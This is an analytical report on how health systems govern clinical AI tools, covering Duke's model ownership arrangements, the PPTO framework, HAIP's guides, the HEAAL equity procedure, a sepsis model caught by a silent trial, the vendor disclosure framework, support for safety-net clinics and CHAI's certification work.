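Duke Health names a clinical owner and a model owner for every AI tool. It has added an AI flag to its ordinary system for reporting safety incidents. When someone flags a report, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the investigation, and the two owners carry out the remedy. This avoids a second reporting system, but it works only if someone suspects that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues note that patients mostly cannot see these tools and that staff are not always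 aware of them.

People who own a model also leave their jobs. Balu and Hasan list deciding who owns the model as a one-off task for Sepsis Watch, whereas Joyce and colleagues advise reassigning accountability whenever people change jobs. Reassigning it is safer, given what interviewees said about turnover.

### The PPTO framework

In 2026, HAIP researchers Kim, Hasan, Balu and colleagues described the People, Process, Technology and Operations (PPTO) framework in *npj Digital Medicine*. It sets out what a health system needs to organize this work. Duke had already used the first three headings for its oversight of clinical algorithms, which began in January 2021.

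*Organizational Governance of AI* (Hasan and Sendak, 2024) presented an earlier version and described interviews with 12 people at one unnamed institution about how it governed AI and what it needed. The team then worked with the site lead to map who should be involved and how a tool should move through review, and sorted its recommendations under the four headings. The interviews revealed the same gap after launch. One clinician asked, "Performance dropped by 5%. What should we do?" and said no procedure existed for answering the question.

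*Establishing AI Governance in Healthcare Delivery*, a summary from the trade publication HealthManagement.org, outlines the 2026 version. Under People, a health system creates a governance committee with subcommittees for implementation and monitoring, quantitative assessment, ethics and law, and day-to-day operations. Members have clinical, technical, social, informatics, operational and regulatory expertise, and receive continuing training. The health system regularly updates the membership to avoid concentrating control among a few people.

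Under Process, departments register every AI product with the committee, which assigns it to limited or full review based on its risk. A product under limited review gets a brief assessment and may skip the later decision points. The committee examines a product under full review at set points from development through monitoring.

In Hasan and Sendak's version, for example, tools that deal directly with patients, draft visit notes or schedule appointments in ways that could limit access to care get full review. Billing software, facility maintenance robots, research tools and AI built into regulated hardware get limited review. Limited review is debatable for regulated hardware, because a federal review before sale cannot show how a device will perform years later in a particular hospital. If the committee does not review the device again, the department has to find any drift itself.

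In the 2024 version, the committee decides whether a product under full review can have a silent trial, go live and continue after launch, and later whether to decommission it. The committee also sets the monitoring requirements and thresholds. The department is responsible for the clinical need, the budget, the burden on staff and "clear product ownership and management". This division of responsibility is clearer than what the 2023 interviewees described, but a poorer department could be responsible for monitoring it cannot afford.

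The Technology domain covers the systems needed for oversight. A health system needs software to register and track tools, storage for model documents, a secure place to test models on old records, and a live environment that monitors data quality, operations and outcomes. It must also document who owns this infrastructure and who pays for it.

The researchers added a fourth domain, operations, to the older three-part model. An executive sponsor below the chief executive coordinates the work and reports on it. The budget covers initial investment, individual projects and the continuing cost of governance, which has a defined share. The health system also measures efficiency, adaptability, and safety and effectiveness, and involves patients from the community. The budget for continuing governance may be the most useful of these, since much of the work that interviewees described starts after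 the launch, when a project team may have moved on.

### A Canadian hospital system tries it

In *Establishing organizational AI governance in healthcare*, Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2025) describe applying the framework at a large Canadian hospital system early in its adoption of AI. They interviewed stakeholders about the organization's strengths, gaps and priorities, then held workshops where participants adapted the framework to local needs.

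According to *Building Practical AI Governance in Healthcare*, HealthManagement.org's summary of the study, the hospital system had several AI tools but no unified way to govern them. It had some capabilities in the People, Process and Technology domains but had not developed Operations. Monitoring, documentation and feedback were often missing, and nobody provided ethical oversight of AI in clinical practice.

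The hospital system formally adopted AI governance policies and created a subcommittee of its digital health committee. The subcommittee's members represent patients and clinical, technical, ethics and research staff. Workshop participants supported a central inventory of AI tools, risk-based oversight and an annual review of the subcommittee's membership. The organization kept the initial requirements simple so it could expand them gradually, and the subcommittee began to refine the policies by testing them on different uses of AI.

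Participants departed from the 2024 version by wanting the committee to oversee AI but not to decide whether the hospital adopts a tool. They left operational decisions to department heads. This keeps decisions close to the people who know the work, and may have made the committee easier to accept. It also raises the question of what happens when the committee has concerns about a tool that a department wants to keep. Participants still worried about technical ownership and long-term costs, so the new structure had not fully settled who would look after each tool.

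The study's abstract lists the policies and the committee as its results and mentions no measured effect on safety or patient care. *Establishing AI Governance in Healthcare Delivery* reports no such effect for the framework either. Kim and colleagues conclude from the Canadian work that PPTO is practical and adaptable. The support for this is limited to one hospital system, which had little governance and managed to set some up with help from researchers who had developed the framework. To show that the arrangement protects patients, a study would have to report things such as how quickly the hospital noticed a failing model and whether anyone then switched it off.

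## How did the findings become guidance, and has the guidance been tested?

HAIP published its first guidance in May 2023, a month before Kim and colleagues presented the interview study. It later added a procedure for checking whether an AI tool may worsen health inequities and a list of what to ask vendors. There is some evidence that people can follow this guidance, but very little on whether it improves care.

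### The 2023 guides

The guides are free web pages grouped under the eight decision points. Hasan and Sendak count 31 by August 2023. They cover AI that informs diagnosis or treatment, or ranks patients for scarce services. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Health AI Partnership Publishes Best-Practice Guides* (2023), HAIP planned to keep the guides current through new interviews, workshops and case studies. Smith writes in *Health care AI is here*, an article for the American Medical Association, that each guide first explains why an issue matters and then gives the steps. Mark Sendak, then at the Duke institute, told Smith that readers should be able to "pop in" for help with one problem and come back weeks later for another.

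The first decision point, choosing a problem, has guides on five tasks: finding problems across the organization, ranking them, working out their downstream effects, establishing their dimensions, and judging which technical approaches would suit them. In a hypothetical example, staff at a clinic worried about missed appointments would first compare this problem with the clinic's others, then find out which patients miss visits and why, and whether a fix would create work for the front desk. They would consider a predictive model only at the end, and by then they might have learned that offering patients rides would help more.

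Balu and Hasan illustrate this decision point with Duke's yearly selection of projects. Leaders set four or five priorities, and frontline staff propose projects and revise them with the managers who control the resources. Reviewers choose about 20 proposals for oral pitches, then select about ten of those to carry out. A small clinic could also get staff and managers to agree early, but it would struggle to run the whole competition.

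In August 2023 HAIP released tables that match its guides to four outside documents. One was the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The others were the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an executive order on federal agencies' use of AI, and a World Health Organization framework on evidence for AI medical devices. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation wrote that the tables let users "ensure compliance" with the principles in these documents. That claim is too strong, because compliance depends on what a hospital does, and its staff could read every guide without monitoring any of its AI tools. The tables can save a compliance officer the work of matching the texts by hand.

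### The equity workshop

The interviews had produced no agreement on how to judge whether a tool would worsen health inequities, so HAIP held a workshop on that question on February 15, 2023. The 77 participants came from ten healthcare organizations and four other partners.

Two teams presented models that their organizations had built. The model from NewYork-Presbyterian predicted postpartum depression, and the one from the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation sorted patients into groups to help plan services. After each presentation, participants discussed the model in groups of up to eight, and invited experts responded.

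The organizers kept individual statements confidential and did not invite regulators, journalists or AI vendors. Sendak and colleagues report that participants gave an average rating of 4.63 out of 5 for feeling safe to share their experiences, although only 30 of the 77 answered the survey. Participants probably needed this privacy to speak candidly, but excluding vendors meant that nobody could ask them which of the proposed checks they could support.

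Six people then turned the case studies and the discussion into a procedure called Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL): a clinician, a community representative, a computer scientist, a lawyer, a project manager and a social scientist. Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, describe its five domains:

- Accountability: who answers for the tool and its possible harms, and how they will monitor it.
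- Fairness: whether the model and the care around it treat groups of patients equitably.
- Fitness for purpose: whether the tool suits the problem and the patients, and whether a simpler method would do.
- Reliability and validity: whether the output is consistent and accurate.
- Transparency: whether users and patients can learn how the tool works and what could go wrong.

The first version of the guidance grouped its procedures by domain. Data scientists at Duke tried it on an algorithm that predicts sepsis in children, and had to go back and forth, repeating similar analyses under different headings. They suggested organizing the procedures by the eight decision points instead. They also wanted plainer instructions, such as whose approval to seek rather than whom to "engage". A project manager and two data scientists then tried the second version on the same algorithm. They liked the new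 order, and the manager found the work substantial but manageable.

The team dropped a sixth domain, policy and regulation, from HEAAL. HAIP leaders with regulatory expertise warned that involving compliance staff in a few steps would not cover the subject, and the team decided that no single set of procedures could fit every use of AI in every state. The decision was reasonable, but it removed guidance that hospitals wanted. A federal rule finalized in April 2024 made hospitals liable for discrimination that results from their use of AI, and those using HEAAL have to work out their legal obligations themselves.

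### How HEAAL works

A hospital follows 37 procedures to assess an existing tool and 34 to assess one it is developing. An existing tool needs more because someone has to check that it suits its new setting. Each procedure lists the people and data it requires.

Before testing a model, staff search the research literature and their own records for existing inequities, and ask clinicians and patients about them. They then set an equity goal, which may be only to avoid widening a gap, and choose fairness measures to match. Patients from disadvantaged groups help design the new workflow. The hospital tests the model on old and live data, explains it to those affected, and after launch tracks whether the gap is moving toward the goal. If it is not, the hospital updates or decommissions the tool.

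HEAAL's most useful idea may be to treat a model's fairness separately from its effect on patients. A model could predict missed appointments equally well for every group, but if a clinic uses it to double-book the patients most likely to miss a visit, those who do turn up have to share a slot. These may well be patients without a car or paid time off. Kim and colleagues cite a published case in which such double-booking would have worsened inequities.

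The opposite can also happen. In an invented example, groups A and B each include 100 people with chronic kidney disease, but doctors have diagnosed only half of those in group B. A model flags 100 people in each group, 80 of whom really have the disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged people who have the disease | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged people with a diagnosis on record | 80 | 40 |
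| Share of flags that look correct on old records | 80% | 40% |

The model appears half as reliable for group B in the records, so a hospital might reject it as unfair. If the hospital tested everyone the model flagged, it could find 40 people in group B with undiagnosed kidney disease. But the hospital can't tell from the records alone whether the model is less reliable for group B or diagnoses are missing. Kim and colleagues therefore call for using such a tool in live care, with a proper diagnostic workup for all high-risk patients. Testing a random sample of flagged patients from both groups first would cost less and would catch a model that really is worse for group B.

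Records can also overstate a problem. Kim and colleagues cite records of child abuse and of behavioral emergencies in which staff restrain a patient. If bias affected who was given these labels, a model that reproduces them accurately will also reproduce the bias.

### Has anyone tested HEAAL?

The two usability tests show that data scientists at Duke, which coordinates HAIP, could follow the procedures for one algorithm built there. Tests of this kind can't show that the framework is "valid", as Kim and colleagues call it. They do not report whether the exercise changed the sepsis algorithm or anyone's care. They acknowledge that hospitals buy most of their AI, whereas all three example models were built in-house, and that nobody had validated HEAAL for generative AI.

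NewYork-Presbyterian and the Parkland center planned to apply HEAAL to their own models and publish the results. HAIP promised case studies in 2023, and Sendak and colleagues promised them again in June 2024. Neither NewYork-Presbyterian nor the Parkland center appears to have published one by December 2026. *Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) describes getting a postpartum depression model ready for clinical use at NewYork-Presbyterian. It is probably not the promised study, because it came out in March 2024, when the HEAAL application was still a plan.

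One step in HAIP's guidance, the silent trial, has better evidence behind it. Balu and Hasan describe a pediatric sepsis model at Duke, quite possibly the one used to test HEAAL. The team trained it on 17,491 patient encounters and checked it on 6,545 later ones, and it did well on both. When the team then ran it silently on live data for two months, they expected two alarms a day and got 30. The model was raising an alarm for almost every emergency department patient within an hour of arrival.

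The cause was label leakage, meaning the training data contained clues to the answer that the model would not have in real use. The team retrained the model without layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside a neural network and was apparently the source of the leak. On a measure of how well the model picked out the few children with sepsis, where 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.483 to 0.01. Its score on a more common measure, which gives more credit for recognizing the many children without sepsis, fell only from 0.816 to 0.782, so anyone who relied on that measure could have thought the new version was nearly as good.

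This is a single case from the institution that teaches the method. Still, the silent trial exposed a bad model that a test on thousands of more recent records had missed, and it did so before any clinician had to deal with the alarms.

### The AI Vendor Disclosure Framework

HAIP turned to the interviewees' complaints about vendors in a later project. Kpodzro and colleagues described the result, the AI Vendor Disclosure Framework, in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026. It is free, and hospitals can adapt it. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* lists its five domains:

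| Domain | What the vendor should disclose |
|---|---|
| System capabilities and intended use | What the system does, for whom, and whom it affects |
| System performance and compliance | Performance figures, possible biases, risks and regulatory status |
| Data stewardship | Security, data quality, retention, and any secondary use of the data |
| Integration requirements | Total cost, technical needs, staff and timeline |
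| Lifecycle management | The vendor's duties for support, monitoring and maintenance |

Sendak, who helped develop the framework, wrote that vendors did not supply enough information for a purchase, so leaders at several institutions were already compiling their own vendor assessments when HAIP brought them together. The list therefore grew out of buyers' actual questions.

Sendak also argued that a short model label is not enough for buyers, who need information that is "much more comprehensive across domains and much more detailed". He led the Duke team that proposed "Model Facts" labels in 2020. These labels list a tool's purpose, performance and warnings for frontline clinicians, along with when not to use it. He seems right that buyers need more. A nurse needs to know that a sepsis model is unsuitable for children, but the hospital's purchasing staff also need to know whether the vendor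 may reuse patient data, what installation will cost, and who repairs the model when the record software changes.

Sendak now runs Vega Health, which is building a marketplace of healthcare AI tools that have proved safe and effective in real use. The company stands to gain if hospitals demand more evidence than they can collect themselves. But the argument does not depend on his word, since HAIP's interviewees made the same complaint while he was still at Duke. The list itself still needs to be tested. HAIP could send it to 20 vendors, count how many answer in full, and check whether any hospital then changes a purchasing decision.

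### Five safety-net providers

Balu and Hasan acknowledge that national best practices often assume technical capacity that small clinics do not have. To address this, HAIP created the Practice Network, a free 12-month program that began in August 2024. Each of the five participating providers chose one AI tool to introduce.

| Location | Tool |
|---|---|
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | Prediction of missed appointments, from the record vendor Epic |
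| Flagstaff, Arizona | AI scribe, which drafts notes from conversations with patients |
| Cleveland, Texas | AI scribe |
| San Diego, California | FDA-approved screening for diabetic eye disease |
| Raleigh, North Carolina | Epic's sepsis model, version 2 |

HAIP gave each provider a mentor and a project plan built around the eight decision points. Specialists in law, governance, community engagement and Epic's software held office hours. The event announcement *The Little Clinic That Could* identifies the Arizona participant as North Country HealthCare, a community health center, by naming its medical officer, Jennifer Cortes. Cortes met Sendak at HAIP's free webinars, and he encouraged her to apply, according to Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’*. One concern at the center was that people would start using AI on their own, without guardrails.

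Participants liked the program. One credited it with helping to build a structure for evaluating AI, and another said that the team had gained confidence. Balu and Hasan presented these comments, which program staff had chosen, in June 2025, two months before the program was due to end. They give no figures on safety, time saved or patients' health. At that point, participants still needed tools for assessing vendors, telling patients about AI and monitoring it, as well as money and legal and technical experts.

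A report from Minneapolis would be especially valuable because HEAAL's double-booking example also concerns a tool that predicts missed appointments. In its July 2026 report, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (2026) mentions only one completed intake of five providers and says it is exploring ways to continue with North Carolina's Office of Rural Health.

### The cost of following the guidance

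Sendak and other HAIP leaders warn that the investment HEAAL requires "could be beyond reach for most" healthcare organizations. A hospital can't simply reuse another's assessment, because the same tool may reduce inequity in one place and increase it in another. Preparing the data also takes a lot of work. Duke ran 389 checks on whether the data for its pediatric sepsis model were complete, correctly formatted and plausible.

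Kim and colleagues want federal agencies to support this local work, and suggest that insurers pay more for tools that have passed a rigorous HEAAL assessment. They predict that without such incentives, hospitals that want to avoid discrimination will avoid AI altogether. But hospitals can also use AI without such an assessment, and in the 2024 federal survey, about a quarter of the hospitals with predictive AI had not evaluated it for bias.

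They also worry that HEAAL could become a "rubber stamp" if a hospital chose a convenient group of patients or reported only favorable results, then advertised its commitment to equity. They propose independent registries, like those for clinical trials, where a hospital would record its planned assessment and report its progress. A registry would make selective reporting easier to spot, but hospitals would need a reason to join.

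In the editorial *Making shiny objects illuminating*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2025) make the broader criticism that recommendations from HAIP and similar groups have no mandatory power and may be too idealistic to be practical. Their institutions include Mayo Clinic and NewYork-Presbyterian, both HAIP members, so the criticism comes from people familiar with the field. They do not say which recommendations they find impractical.

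HAIP's leaders had conceded much of this a year earlier in their warnings about cost. They have responded by offering direct help and campaigning for public and philanthropic funding. The help is sensible but very small in scale, at five providers in a year in a country that has 7,000 hospitals by Sendak's count. Some of the burden may be avoidable. *Navigating the AI Landscape for the Health Care Safety Net*, from the Center for Care Innovations, includes advice that most organizations can train existing IT, compliance and legal staff instead of creating an AI team. Those staff would still need time for the work.

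Other frameworks have the same weakness. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 publications and found HEAAL among the seven broadest, covering six of seven areas of governance. It concluded that existing frameworks mostly suit large academic health systems, and proposed five levels of governance so that a small hospital could aim for one it can afford. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 frameworks on how well they addressed feasibility, resources and other practical matters. Seventeen scored 3 or less out of 7, mostly because they contained little information on these matters.

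### CHAI and the Joint Commission

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is the best-known alternative to HAIP. Its members include companies that develop AI products, and it charges for participation. Its advice is similar to HAIP's. An assurance guide from CHAI (2024) also covers planning, local validation, a small pilot and monitoring at scale, in that order, so a hospital that already follows one set of guidance would probably learn little about the basic sequence from the other.

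CHAI has a stronger means of getting hospitals to act than anything HAIP can offer. More than 150 people from over 100 organizations helped to write its 2026 governance playbooks, which correspond to a voluntary certification that the Joint Commission is developing, according to HIT Consultant. Because the certification will be voluntary, the criticism by Zhang and colleagues still applies. But the Joint Commission already accredits hospitals, and a hospital can show its certificate to patients, insurers and its own board. If the certification checks mainly for policies and committees, however, it could become the kind of rubber stamp that HEAAL's developers feared.

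24x7 reports that the playbooks also cover outside suppliers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) covers them too, but focuses more on cybersecurity and on components that reach a product through subcontractors or open-source software. A vendor could now receive overlapping requests based on three different documents. HAIP set out to save each hospital from having to invent its own process, and the guidance bodies would help if they agreed on one set of questions for vendors.

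CHAI has also begun working with poorer providers, as HAIP does. Healthcare Dive reports that CHAI and the National Association of Community Health Centers are developing a curriculum for health center staff and a certification for vendors that want to sell to the centers. The two organizations also plan to study how AI affects the health of the centers' patients, which HAIP has not yet measured in its published work.
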